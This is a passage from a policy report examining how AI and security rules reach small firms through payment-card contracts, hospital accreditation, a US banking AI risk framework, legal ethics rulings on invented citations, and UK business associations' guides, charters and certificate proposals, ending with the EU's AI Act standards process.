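The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) reaches small firms through a contract they can hardly avoid. The large card companies wrote the standard to protect card details. To accept cards, a shop signs an agreement with a bank or payment company, and the agreement requires the shop to meet the standard. Small merchants usually assess themselves with a questionnaire, and the payment company can charge them a fee or drop them if they don't comply.

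In principle this solves the free-rider problem, because a café that could not take cards would lose much of its trade.

But few small organisations seem to realise that they follow the standard. When the Cyber Essentials evaluators asked organisations which other security schemes they used, 6% of micro and 9% of small certificate holders named PCI DSS. Among organisations that had never held Cyber Essentials, 1% of micro organisations and none of the 154 small ones named it, compared with 13% of large ones.

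Many more small organisations than that almost certainly take card payments. Some may comply without recognising the name, especially if they use a card terminal that keeps card details away from their own computers. Others may have ticked the boxes on a questionnaire and forgotten it. The figures measure only recognition, so they cannot separate these two groups. The payment company has made the first group safer without the owners' help, but it has only collected signatures from the second, which is symbolic adoption.

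An AI rule imposed by contract could help small firms or have little effect. If a software supplier prevented its booking assistant from seeing card details, every café that bought the assistant would benefit. If the supplier instead added a clause requiring "responsible use", most owners would probably accept it without reading it.

### Sharing warnings within a sector

Information-sharing and analysis centres take a more cooperative approach. Organisations in one sector, such as banking or energy, report attacks to their centre, which uses the reports to warn the other members. Each member benefits from the others' reports, but can also free-ride by reading the warnings and never reporting anything.

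Small firms are badly placed to take part because most have nobody to read the warnings, judge which ones matter and act on them. In the Breaches Survey, only 11% of businesses of all sizes had used or invested in threat intelligence, meaning information about current attacks and attackers. Of the businesses that identified a breach or attack, 40% reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the organisation. Those reports could have gone to a bank or an IT company, so the share that would report to a sector's centre is probably lower.

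A small firm can still benefit from shared warnings without joining a group, because its IT company can act on them for all its clients at once. About 44% of micro firms and 64% of small firms have an outside cybersecurity provider. One medium-sized construction firm said its provider usually spots problems first, and now also looks for vulnerabilities and fixes them.

### What made small firms act

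Customer demand was the biggest reason small firms applied for Cyber Essentials, and contracts with banks brought them under the payment card standard. Built-in settings and IT companies probably did more than customers or banks to spread everyday protections. Information-sharing centres offer small firms useful warnings but give them little reason to take part and no staff to do so. Trade associations were not the main source of pressure in any of these cases, although a few organisations told the Cyber Essentials evaluators that a trade body had required the certificate.

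Associations are better placed to prepare their members for pressure from others. After the Law Society's webinar, the director at Kirbys expected other businesses to ask for a certificate one day, and the firm got one before they did. A letting agents' association could do the same for AI by asking large landlords what they plan to require and telling its members before the questionnaires arrive.

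## How do regulated sectors and licensed professions pass on AI rules?

Solicitors, such as those at Kirbys, answer to a regulator that can stop them from practising. Unlike guidance for cafés, an association's AI guidance in law, accountancy, banking and health care can be backed by a licence, an accreditation or an official inspection.

Governments often send AI rules through authorities that already oversee a sector. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines places that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union. The binding duties there fall on deployers, supervised firms and others who buy or use AI, and the institutions responsible already regulated them for other reasons. But only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law. The study leaves out the United States,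 where banking and health care also rely on existing authorities and mostly voluntary rules, in much the same way.

### Hospitals and the body that accredits them

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of US hospitals. Its approval is valuable because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, generally accepts it as evidence that a hospital meets the conditions for payment. In June 2025 the commission partnered with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians. The Joint Commission (2025) said the partners would promote good practice on AI in more than 80% of US health care organisations and programmes.

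The first result was Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, which came out that September. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, incident reporting, bias and training. The commission reviewed several earlier frameworks, including CHAI's own and the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. It also surveyed its accredited hospitals about what would help them. Most of the guidance concerns things a deployer can control, because it does not cover how developers should build AI tools.

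Much of it suits a small organisation. A clinic should put someone with suitable technical expertise in charge, "ideally in AI if available", but it does not need a separate AI team. Staff should check a tool often if it informs decisions about patients, and only periodically if it handles paperwork. If AI contributes to harm or a near miss, they should record this in their existing incident system and, where appropriate, send an anonymised report to an independent organisation that can warn others. ISED left incident records out of its advice to small firms, but a clinic that already logs medication errors can log AI errors with little extra effort.

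One part of the guidance restates the law. Under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, a clinic generally needs a special contract with any supplier that handles identifiable patient data. A receptionist who pastes a patient's record into a personal chatbot account could put the clinic in breach of HIPAA, whether or not the clinic has adopted the voluntary parts of the guidance.

Monitoring is much harder for a small hospital. The Joint Commission and CHAI want organisations to regularly test how well their tools perform. But the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), a Microsoft-sponsored paper, points out that rural hospitals often have too few patients and technical staff to adapt an outside model to local conditions or maintain it.

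Low patient numbers also make testing unreliable. Suppose a rural hospital treats 20 patients a year for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and buys an AI tool that should detect 90% of cases. A tool that performs as promised will miss two cases a year on average, while one that detects only 80% will miss four. Chance can easily hide this difference. The 90% tool has a 13% chance of missing four or more cases in a year, and the 80% tool has a 21% chance of missing two or fewer.

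If ten such hospitals pooled their results, they would have 200 cases. The good tool would miss about 20 of them and the poor one about 40, a difference that would be hard to overlook. An accreditor can order a hospital to monitor its tools, but the hospital may have too few cases on its own to tell a good tool from a poor one. An association of rural hospitals could organise the pooling.

### What a small clinic is told to do

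In May 2026 CHAI published eight playbooks that explain how to put the guidance into practice. CHAI (2026) says more than 100 health care organisations contributed, from teaching hospitals to community health centres. CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for health centres in New York, condenses the playbooks into a form that a clinic manager might read.

The first step on the slides is "Inventory current AI tools in use". This idea probably comes from the standards agency NIST, which advises organisations to verify that their AI policies cover systems already in use and third-party systems. The Joint Commission and CHAI then made whoever oversees AI responsible for managing both bought-in and in-house tools. CHAI lists the NIST framework among its resources, but the wording changed at each stage, so NIST's influence isn't certain. The slides' version is the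 shortest and the most useful to a clinic, because a manager can act on it by asking staff what they use and checking the software bills.

Other steps suit a small clinic less well. CHAI acknowledges that health centres have stretched compliance teams and little bargaining power with suppliers, yet it tells them to form a committee from several departments, add AI terms to contracts and require suppliers to be open about training data. A clinic with eight staff has few, if any, separate departments, and a large software company has little reason to rewrite a contract for it. CHAI's suggestion that centres share services with their peers is more realistic.

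CHAI's risk-rating tool has a similar problem. One example on the slides is a chatbot that books appointments for outpatient clinics. A product gets the worst rating for data transparency if the clinic has no access to the data behind the model. Almost every product built on a frontier developer's model would get this rating, so it will rarely help a clinic choose between products. The rating for human review is more useful, because the clinic can improve it by having a receptionist confirm each booking.

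Rural hospitals can also use the Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), which accompanies a ready-made policy and explains at each stage why a rural hospital's situation differs. For example, rural patients may be underrepresented in the data behind a tool. Some hospitals have managed on their own. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, a sponsored article by Batchelder and Dale, describes how North Country Hospital, a small rural hospital, set up its own process for evaluating AI tools.

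### A certificate that nobody has to hold

The Joint Commission began certifying organisations for responsible use of AI in June 2026. Any health care organisation can apply, even one the commission has not accredited, and the certificate covers the organisation's practices, not the AI products it uses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. This review appears to go further than the chemical industry's audits of management systems. Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026) reports that reviewers trace every AI tool much as they would in a hospital survey.

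A hospital that ignores the AI guidance loses only the chance of a certificate. It keeps its accreditation, which gives it a route to Medicare payments, unless its use of AI breaks another requirement. The commission could change this by moving the AI standards into accreditation, but small hospitals would then face the monitoring problem with their accreditation at risk.

There is little evidence of uptake so far. The first holder, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), is New Jersey's largest health network and can afford specialists that a rural hospital cannot. It earned the certificate within two months of the launch, so it is not surprising that no small organization held one by then. According to CHAI's slides, which give no source for either figure, 72% of health systems use or are piloting AI, and under 30% have formal rules for governing it.

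US health care has also not settled who should set the rules for AI, who should validate the models and who should bear the cost when they fail, according to *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI* (Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, 2026). A small clinic that follows the guidance exactly could still end up in a dispute with its supplier over a serious error.

### How one NIST sentence reached the banks

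Banking has stronger supervision and much longer guidance. In February 2026 the US Treasury published a framework for managing AI risk in financial services, which its *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* describes as an adaptation of NIST's framework for institutions of all sizes. The Cyber Risk Institute, a non-profit coalition of financial firms and trade associations, developed the Treasury's framework with more than 100 financial organisations, according to KPMG's *Deconstructing the Cyber Risk Institute FS AI RMF* (2026). KPMG contributed to the framework and sells services to help firms use it.

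The institute kept NIST's structure and some of its wording, so its framework is easy to trace back to NIST. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) NIST AI 600-1* (2025) reproduces NIST's item GOVERN 1.1: "Legal and regulatory requirements involving AI are understood, managed, and documented." Item GV-1.1 of the banking framework contains the same sentence.

Below that NIST sentence, which describes a desired outcome, the institute added a "control objective" that describes what a bank should do. The bank identifies the laws, contracts and sector rules that apply to its use of AI, writes them into its policies and procedures, and keeps checking that it complies as those requirements change. For each objective, a separate reference guide gives five example controls and four examples of evidence that a compliance officer can use to show the work was done.

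### The jump from 21 controls to 126

A bank that makes little use of AI needs only some of the 230 control objectives. Each bank fills in a questionnaire that places it in one of four stages. The numbers of objectives below come from FTI Consulting's *Banking's AI Rulebook* (2026), and the descriptions come from KPMG. The last column is an illustration based on an assumed two hours of staff time per objective.

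| Stage | How the bank uses AI | Control objectives | Staff hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | Not in critical functions, and no modern AI | 21 | 42 |
| Minimal | For non-critical tasks, away from customers and sensitive data | 126 | 252 |
| Evolving | To drive some outcomes, but not critical decisions | 193 | 386 |
| Embedded | For autonomous decisions in critical functions | 230 | 460 |

The number of objectives rises most just as a small bank starts to use AI. *New AI Risk Management Guides Can Help Community Banks* (Kuehner-Hebert, 2026) quotes the risk adviser Brendt Lauck, who describes community banks as "just getting their feet wet" with tools such as Copilot and ChatGPT, which staff use to summarise emails and draft documents. That use is probably enough to move a bank from the first stage to the second, which adds 105 objectives. At two hours per objective, the second stage would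 take about five times as many hours as the letting agency's first year with its chatbot.

A customer chatbot could move the same bank into the third stage. The questionnaire starts with the most advanced stage and places the bank in the first one where any of six statements fits, so a single use of AI can decide the result. FTI Consulting finds the right stage debatable for a bank that has a customer chatbot and gives all its staff ChatGPT. It recommends the higher stage because a bank that underestimates its use of AI may miss controls it needs. That is sensible if staff might be entering customers' data, but FTI may also benefit from the recommendation, since it sells advice to banks that have long lists of controls to meet.

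A bank also has to know which AI tools it uses before it can answer the questionnaire. FTI points out that this inventory is itself one of the framework's requirements, so a bank must carry out part of the framework to learn which parts apply. CHAI's slides put the inventory first, which is more practical. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler mentions a Quick Start Guide for banks at an early stage, which may help.

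A bank with a compliance department can probably manage all of this. Many community banks have more than 50 employees and are small only by banking standards. A firm of five mortgage brokers would find even the 21 objectives a burden.

### What the community banks' association adds

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) gave feedback throughout the drafting of the framework, Kuehner-Hebert reports in the association's own magazine. ICBA's *Artificial Intelligence & Community Banking* explains that the association also formed a task force and advisory group of close to 100 people from community banks because many industry initiatives concentrate on the largest institutions. It is unclear which of the framework's 230 objectives would have been different without ICBA.

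Anjelica Dortch, an ICBA vice president, told Kuehner-Hebert that banks should ask suppliers what data they used to train a model, where it came from and how old it is. As an example of how to limit a customer's AI agent, Dortch said the agent could move $100 a month from a current account to savings, but should not be able to change the customer's address, email or password. This example explains the principle of least privilege in terms any bank employee would understand. A cashier would not have learned that rule from NIST's sentence about legal requirements or the institute's control objective.

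ICBA also released a guide to AI security in June, which community bankers on its task force wrote for their colleagues (ICBA, 2026). Only members can open it, according to ICBA's *Enhance Team Performance on AI*. In Olson's terms, this is a way to attract members, but it also keeps the advice from banks that have not joined. ICBA adds very little to other material it passes on. Its news item about the Treasury's framework repeated the department's description almost word for word.

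### Strong supervisors, few rules on chatbots

US bank regulators can inspect banks, order changes and impose fines. However, banks do not have to use the framework, as Illinois Lawyer Now (2026) notes, so regulators cannot fine a bank merely for skipping a control objective.

Regulators' own guidance barely covers the AI tools that small banks are most likely to use. In April 2026, the regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on faulty models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still apply to these tools.

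The industry's framework therefore fills a gap that regulators left. An inspector can object on general grounds if a bank has no control over its staff's use of ChatGPT, and the framework gives both the inspector and the bank a detailed account of what good control might look like. Lowenstein Sandler expects many of the framework's controls to face supervisory review and notes that state regulators look to such guidance for emerging best practice. Banks could gradually come to feel obliged to follow the framework, even though it is voluntary.

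It is not known how many banks use the framework or whether it has prevented any harm. Kuehner-Hebert cites a Grant Thornton survey of 950 business leaders, in which 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI said it had increased their revenue, compared with 15% of those still piloting it. The survey compares organisations by how far they have adopted AI, so it is not evidence that adopting the framework benefits a bank.

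### An accountants' institute passes on a warning

The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) passed on official advice about AI agents in a much shorter form. In May 2026, it told members about guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK in a few lines at the end of *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026).

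An accountant who reads those lines learns that the guidance covers privilege (what an agent has permission to do), configuration, accountability and best practice, but doesn't learn any rule they could apply. Tandem, a software company that advises community financial institutions, quotes a much more usable sentence from what appears to be the same guidance: "Organizations should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks." An accountant could apply that immediately by keeping an agent away from clients' tax records.

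ICAEW can discipline its members, but it did not present the advice as a duty, and nobody checks whether members have read it. An accountant whose AI agent sent one client's accounts to another could still be disciplined under a confidentiality rule much older than AI. The institute missed an opportunity to explain that connection, which would have mattered beyond the profession because many small firms take their technology questions to an accountant.

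### Lawyers and invented cases

Law offers the clearest examples of enforcement. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. They had filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and had stood by the citations after the court questioned them. The judge didn't need a special rule on AI because lawyers already had a duty to check what they file.

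The American Bar Association (ABA) published its main ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, about a year later. AI developers had long warned that chatbots can give wrong answers. The ABA turned this warning into a professional duty for lawyers to check a tool's output as thoroughly as the tool and the task require, and lawyers remain responsible for the result.

The ABA is a voluntary association and cannot punish anyone for ignoring the opinion. State courts and disciplinary bodies hold the power to suspend or disbar lawyers. But states base their conduct rules largely on the ABA's model rules, so these courts and bodies give weight to the ABA's interpretation of them.

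English courts have also dealt with invented citations. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two such cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*. In *Al-Haroun*, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The court referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that serious misconduct could lead to contempt proceedings. The judges said lawyers already had plenty of guidance on AI and concluded that guidance alone was not enough.

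Invented cases are unusually easy to catch because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every citation, and a judge can confirm in minutes that a case does not exist. The ABA's opinion also requires a lawyer to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what its users type. Nobody outside the firm is likely to notice if a solo practitioner skips this step, although a leak could harm the client more than a false citation would. The same authorities back both rules, but they probably enforce the consent rule far less.

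Penalties have not ended invented citations. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of cases worldwide, though many involved people who represented themselves. More lawyers also use AI now, so the list cannot show whether the average lawyer has become more careful.

### Does the association matter if the regulator has the power?

The association probably adds little on invented citations. Courts were punishing lawyers for them before the ABA published its opinion and would have continued without it. A lawyer who reads about a colleague's fine in the news has already learned the main lesson.

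Associations contribute more where it is unclear what a general duty requires in practice. A lawyer may know that client information is confidential without realising that typing it into a chatbot can disclose it. Community bankers know they must manage risk, but their regulators have not explained in detail what this means for ChatGPT. The ABA's rule on consent and ICBA's limits on agents answer questions that the authorities had left open.

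Professional guidance can also gain force after something goes wrong, because a court or inspector is likely to consult it when deciding what a careful practitioner would have done. A small law firm that followed the guidance has a defence, but one that ignored it has to justify that choice. This gives licensed practitioners a reason to follow voluntary guidance that a café owner mostly lacks. INPO's advice to nuclear operators worked in a similar way, because a regulator could act on the problems INPO found.

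Fear of inspection can also encourage paperwork instead of safety. A bank that expects an inspection has good reason to collect the evidence an inspector will ask for, and may do so before anyone reads what its chatbot tells customers. A bank in the second stage has 504 examples of evidence to choose from, four for each of 126 objectives. A regulator's backing makes symbolic adoption less likely only if inspectors check how people use AI as well as the files.

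Researchers could test what guidance adds to a regulator's power. US state bars published advice on AI at different times, while the duty to check court filings applied throughout. If invented citations became rarer in lawyers' filings soon after each state's advice appeared, compared with states that had not yet issued any, the advice probably helped. Researchers would have to account for the growing use of AI and exclude filings by people without lawyers, and some states may have too few cases for a clear answer. The test would cover only errors that courts can detect.

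## What do general business associations offer on AI?

General business associations offer guides, training and charters on AI, and they lobby the government for clearer rules. They have to rely on persuasion because no regulator can suspend a shopkeeper or a web designer for letting a chatbot mislead customers.

### Guides and short courses

The small-business federation FSB offers free AI advice through an online hub it created with Microsoft. According to The Listing Magazine's *AI Made Simple for Small Businesses*, owners can use the hub without being members. Olson's theory would predict a members-only service, like the US community bankers' guide to AI security. Opening the hub to non-members probably spreads the advice further, although FSB promotes it mainly as a way to save time on paperwork and engage customers.

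FSB and Microsoft also offer a free three-hour online course, Founderz's *AI Skills 4 SMBs*. It lists modules on cybersecurity, AI agents, and ethics and accountability, so it does cover safety. Anyone who finishes gets a Microsoft credential. The credential shows only that one person took the course, and their firm may still, for example, give an AI agent access to the company payment card.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce offers *Small Business B(AI)sics*, a free course for beginners developed with support from Google. The chamber promotes it as a way to grow and streamline operations, and aims to train 40,000 small businesses in three years. The US has more than 30 million small businesses, officially defined as firms with generally up to 500 employees, so the target covers about 0.1% of them.

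Universities seem more willing than associations to put risk first. In the University of Edinburgh's *Responsible AI course to help UK SMEs bridge the AI trust gap*, Ewa Luger, a professor there, describes the course as "not a fast-track to AI success" but a way to understand and manage the risks. Associations have to persuade busy owners to give up an afternoon, and higher productivity is easier to sell. A productivity course with one good module on safety could prevent more errors than a better safety course that few owners take.

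Associations also explain official guidance, which the government can withdraw. For example, the Institute of Directors (IoD) published *The AI Management Essentials tool*, a guide for business leaders to a self-assessment questionnaire that the UK government was developing. The government then announced in DSIT's *Guidance for using the AI Management Essentials tool* (2026) that it would not publish the questionnaire. Most of the 65 responses to its consultation were positive, but some respondents found the language too technical. Others pointed out that a firm using bought-in AI often can't see what data the supplier trained it on.

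The questionnaire was a poor fit for small firms. In its instructions, DSIT suggested that a chief technology officer or software engineer might answer the technical questions, perhaps with help from an AI ethics officer. The department now plans simpler guidance for SMEs that deploy AI, and may add templates.

### A framework written with large firms

Business in the Community is a UK membership organisation that promotes responsible business. Its *Responsible Business in an AI World* (2026) is meant for businesses "of any size and in any sector". But the five member companies it credits are Verizon Business, Deloitte, Grant Thornton and the law firms Pinsent Masons and Shoosmiths, none of which is small. It also lists academics, charities and UKAI, a trade body for AI companies, as contributors, but no general small-business organisation.

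Under the framework, firms should start with ethics, governance and strategy, and can then move on to jobs and skills, diversity, staff wellbeing and the environment. Each firm judges which of four levels it has reached, from "adopting" to "transforming", and should aim for the next one up. Even a firm at the lowest level is supposed to understand some of the risks and opportunities that "megatrends" create for it. The owner of a two-person café is unlikely to think this describes their business.

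Some of the framework's observations apply to small firms. Business in the Community warns that many organisations don't know which AI they use, because it comes built into other software or staff adopt it informally. It also attributes many security incidents to poor implementation and well-intentioned misuse rather than technical failure. A small firm could respond by listing its AI tools and writing a short rule for staff. But the framework's suggestions, which include risk registers, formal impact assessments and consultation between departments, suit a company that already has departments.

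### A university's charter

The most demanding offer for small firms comes from a university. Manchester Metropolitan University's *New charter helps SMEs to adopt AI responsibly* (2026) describes a free two-day programme on data protection, intellectual property, transparency and bias. Firms that achieve charter status get a mark to show customers and face an annual audit. More than £6 million of public research funding supports the initiative, though it may also pay for other work.

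It isn't clear what the auditors will look at. If they read a firm's AI policy but never try its chatbot, they will repeat the mistake of the chemical industry's audits.

Participating firms can also train as auditors and help extend the charter to others. A letting agent would know what to ask another letting agent, much as INPO's borrowed inspectors know what to look for in a nuclear plant. But letting agents in the same city compete for landlords, and an auditor might be hard on a rival or lenient with a friend. The university could avoid this by sending auditors from a different trade, but they would know less about the work.

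Annual audits will also become expensive if the charter succeeds. If 1,000 firms joined and each audit took a day, the charter would need about five full-time auditors. Someone would have to pay them once the public funding ended, unless firms audited one another for free.

### The Confidence Code

FSB has been most ambitious in its lobbying. In July 2026 it published *The Confidence Code*, a report based on a survey and qualitative research. Despite its name, it is not a code of conduct that firms can sign. Business News Wales' *UK Government's AI Reset 'Must Build Trust Among Small Firms'* (2026) lists FSB's main demands: a government-backed certificate called Responsible AI Essentials, vouchers to help firms adopt AI safely, better guidance and training, and standardised "model cards" that explain how AI providers use data. FSB also wants rules on who is liable when AI tools make mistakes,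 according to Caterer Licensee.

FSB argues for all this mainly on economic grounds. It estimates that greater use of AI could add £42 billion a year to the UK economy. Its policy director, Paul Wilson, told MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that the estimate assumes firms already using AI increase their use by half, and half of the firms not using it start.

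The estimate therefore depends on whether new users would gain as much as current users say they have. According to CyberSmart's *AI Essentials* (2026), which discusses FSB's findings, firms using AI for basic tasks reported 3% more revenue on average, and firms using it for more advanced tasks reported 5%. These are owners' estimates, and firms that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI. Among recent adopters, 68% had seen no change in revenue yet.

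FSB also found that firms reporting revenue gains were more likely to have trained staff, gathered their feedback and introduced an AI policy. Wilson told MPs that a policy lets a firm use AI more confidently. If that is right, owners have a selfish reason to write one, and the free-rider problem mostly disappears for that part of a code. But well-run firms are probably more likely both to write policies and to grow, so the survey can't show that a policy raises revenue.

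The emphasis on confidence fits poorly with another FSB finding. Wilson said that firms using AI believe more strongly than non-users that it gives inaccurate answers, so their worries seem to come partly from experience. Female entrepreneurs were slightly more likely than male ones to use AI but reported smaller gains. FSB suggests that concern about liability and responsible use may limit what these women feel able to do with it. Some of them may be right to hold back, at least until someone checks the AI's answers.

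### What a model card would tell an owner

Model cards would save small firms some work. As FSB describes them, they would show what happens to a firm's data, where the provider stores it, whether the provider uses it to train models, who owns the outputs and who is responsible when things go wrong. In the earlier example, the letting agency's director spent three hours reading a supplier's terms on tenants' data, and a standard card could cut this to a few minutes. Wilson told MPs about a fashion business that wanted to use AI to design T-shirts but held off because it couldn't tell who would own the designs.

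CyberSmart would add details such as security controls, records of what the system did, and notice of incidents and changes to the model. Neither list includes how often a product gives wrong answers, although inaccuracy is small firms' most common worry about AI. Developers could publish general test results, but a letting agency couldn't learn from those how often its own chatbot will get a notice period wrong, so it would still have to test the chatbot with its own questions.

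A developer's card also covers only part of the supply chain. A supplier that builds a booking assistant on a frontier developer's model may store customers' data separately, so it would need its own card.

Clear liability rules could help a firm recover its losses from a supplier whose product was at fault. At present, a firm in Air Canada's position may have to compensate the customer whether or not it can recover anything. But if suppliers always had to pay, owners would have less reason to read their chatbots' conversations. FSB doesn't specify in its published demand how to divide the responsibility. In its report on AI safety, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the same Commons committee, since renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps.

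FSB wants compulsory duties for AI companies, but a voluntary certificate and financial help for its own members. It also helped draft the report of the Small Business Regulatory Taskforce (2026), which the government set up to find ways to reduce the regulatory burden on small firms. An association that serves its members will probably prefer rules that bind others. Here the preference is partly justified, because only AI companies can provide the information on a model card.

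### A certificate modelled on Cyber Essentials

FSB proposes that firms assess themselves for the Responsible AI Essentials certificate and that an independent auditor check them. CyberSmart, a security vendor that might benefit from a new certificate, suggests a lighter check. An assessor would review selected evidence from each firm, but run technical tests only on AI systems that can reach sensitive data or take consequential actions.

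CyberSmart would also base its requirements on what a system can do, whatever its supplier calls it. A firm would have to say what information the system can reach, what actions it can complete, which of those actions need approval and whether anyone can reverse them. An owner who uses a writing assistant for adverts would have little to do, while the two-person heating-parts firm in the earlier example would face further requirements because its AI agent could read emails and spend money. This approach directs effort to where mistakes would do the most harm, and it should still work when products change.

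Few firms may apply, however. FSB reports that only 3% of small businesses held Cyber Essentials in 2025, and that cost and time put many off. Vouchers might reduce the cost, but most holders of that certificate first sought it because of their customers, and few customers ask about AI yet. CyberSmart recommends a free toolkit as a first step, with small tasks such as listing the AI tools in use and setting simple rules for company data. The NCSC already runs a similar toolkit for cybersecurity. In its research with 2,500 users, the interactive format led to more action than static guidance.

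### What other witnesses wanted

The other three witnesses at the June hearing had different priorities from FSB's. David Spence of Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, wanted firms to know, before they bought an AI tool, that somebody had checked it. Vinous Ali of the Startup Coalition, which represents companies that build such tools, suggested tax credits for adopting AI.

Dave Sellick, an accountant who works with about 50 businesses, thought small firms should first move their accounts to cloud software, because AI is of limited use without accurate, accessible data. He hadn't yet seen a measurable return from generative AI among these clients, most of whom used a chat assistant for everyday tasks. He was more worried about firms letting AI carry out whole processes alone, since it produces plausible answers that may be wrong.

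None of the four proposed any new duties for small firms that use AI. Sellick was the only one to dwell on what could go wrong inside such a firm, and the only one who did not represent an organisation that promotes small businesses, start-ups or innovation.

### Twenty-nine essays about adoption

The British Chambers of Commerce published *How the UK can become an AI Adoption Superpower*, a collection of 29 essays, in November 2026. Most of the essays address policymakers and business leaders, and the collection sets out no specific actions for small firms. Contributors include executives from Google, Microsoft, Intuit and Xero, which all sell software to small businesses. The chambers do not necessarily endorse the contributors' views.

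Three of the essays have "governance" in their titles, and together they fill about 18 of some 170 pages. Page count is a crude measure, since other essays discuss trust and the last is by the NCSC's chief technology officer. But the introduction leaves little doubt that the main aim is for British firms to adopt AI faster and more deeply. The CBI, another large business group, argues that trust and governance help firms expand their use of AI (CBI's *UK must accelerate trusted AI adoption to drive growth*).

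| Offer | Who wrote it | What a firm does | Who checks | How many have joined | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSB's proposed certificate | FSB | Assesses its own controls | An independent auditor | None, as it is only a proposal | Confidence to use AI more |
| FSB and Microsoft course | FSB and Microsoft | Sends someone on a three-hour course | Nobody checks the firm | Not known | Productivity, with some safety |
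| Business in the Community framework | Staff, with large firms, academics and charities | Picks a level and works towards the next | The firm itself | Not known | Responsibility in general |
| Manchester charter | University experts | Takes a two-day programme and meets the standards | Annual audits | Not known, as it is a month old | Safety and legal risk |
| British Chambers essays | 29 authors | Nothing | Nobody | Nothing to join | Productivity |
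| US Chamber course | The chamber, with Google's support | Takes the training | Not known | Target of 40,000 | Productivity |

### Who belongs to an association?

Most small firms probably belong to no association. The Trade Association Forum's *Annual Benchmarking Survey 2025* (2025) reports that the forum's 180 member associations represent close to 190,000 businesses, about 3% of all UK businesses. Slides from the Trade Association Forum (2025) put SMEs at 88% of members, up from 70% a year earlier. Average membership grew by less than 2%, so the increase more likely reflects a change in which associations answered the survey than a real rise in the SME share.

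Enterprise Nation adds more than 170,000 members, according to *Government must go further with AI support* (Dhaliwal, 2026). If no firm belonged to both groups, their combined share would be about 6%. That figure excludes associations outside the forum.

An older survey gives a much higher figure. Enterprise Nation asked 1,200 companies, and a quarter belonged to a trade or professional body, according to Bdaily's *Small firms under-represented in business groups* (2013). Only 9% were in FSB or a chamber of commerce. A quarter is probably too high for all small firms today, since the survey is 13 years old and one-person businesses may have been less likely to answer it. The true share is probably between 6% and 25%, and 10% is a reasonable guess.

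In 2013, about 64% of respondents found membership too expensive, 40% saw no benefit in it, and 18% thought these groups did not represent their type of business. Free guides remove the cost obstacle, but an owner who sees no use for an association is unlikely to visit its website for advice on AI.

New firms may be the hardest for associations to reach with advice on using AI safely, because they have had little time to join and often have little money for a subscription. Yet Wilson told MPs that about 90% of businesses formed in the last four years use AI, compared with 55% of small firms overall.

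## Do small firms shape AI standards, and can they afford to meet them?

A firm that belongs to no association may still have to follow a standard, because a law or a customer's contract can refer to one. Small firms would therefore benefit from having a say in AI standards. But getting a say takes years of meetings, and proving that a firm meets a standard can cost thousands of pounds a year.

### From a proposal to a published standard

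The European Union relies on standards to fill in the details of the AI Act, its main law on AI. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. Their members are national bodies, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the UK, and they share a committee on AI called JTC 21. A European standard normally goes through five stages:

1. The Commission or a national body proposes a standard, and the committee takes it on.
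2. Experts in a working group write the draft. Most of them join through a national body.
3. National bodies put the draft out for public comment, known as the enquiry. In each country a "mirror committee" of interested organisations agrees on a national position.
4. National bodies vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and national bodies adopt it.

Committees work by consensus, which means that nobody keeps up a serious objection to an important point. It does not require everyone to agree.

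According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews any standard that supports an EU law and, if the standard reflects the law accurately, submits it for listing in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the matching parts of the law. This "presumption of conformity" makes the standard the easiest way to comply, though it is voluntary.

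An international standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to ISO. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, took slightly longer. It covers quality management for companies that supply high-risk AI systems. The Commission requested the AI Act standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025 that it later moved to August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation about the standards committee's work, attributes the delay to the complexity of the subject, the time that consensus takes, and the many experts who were new to drafting standards. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry on EN 18286 would start within weeks. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC announced the standard's publication.

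### How far models move in the meantime

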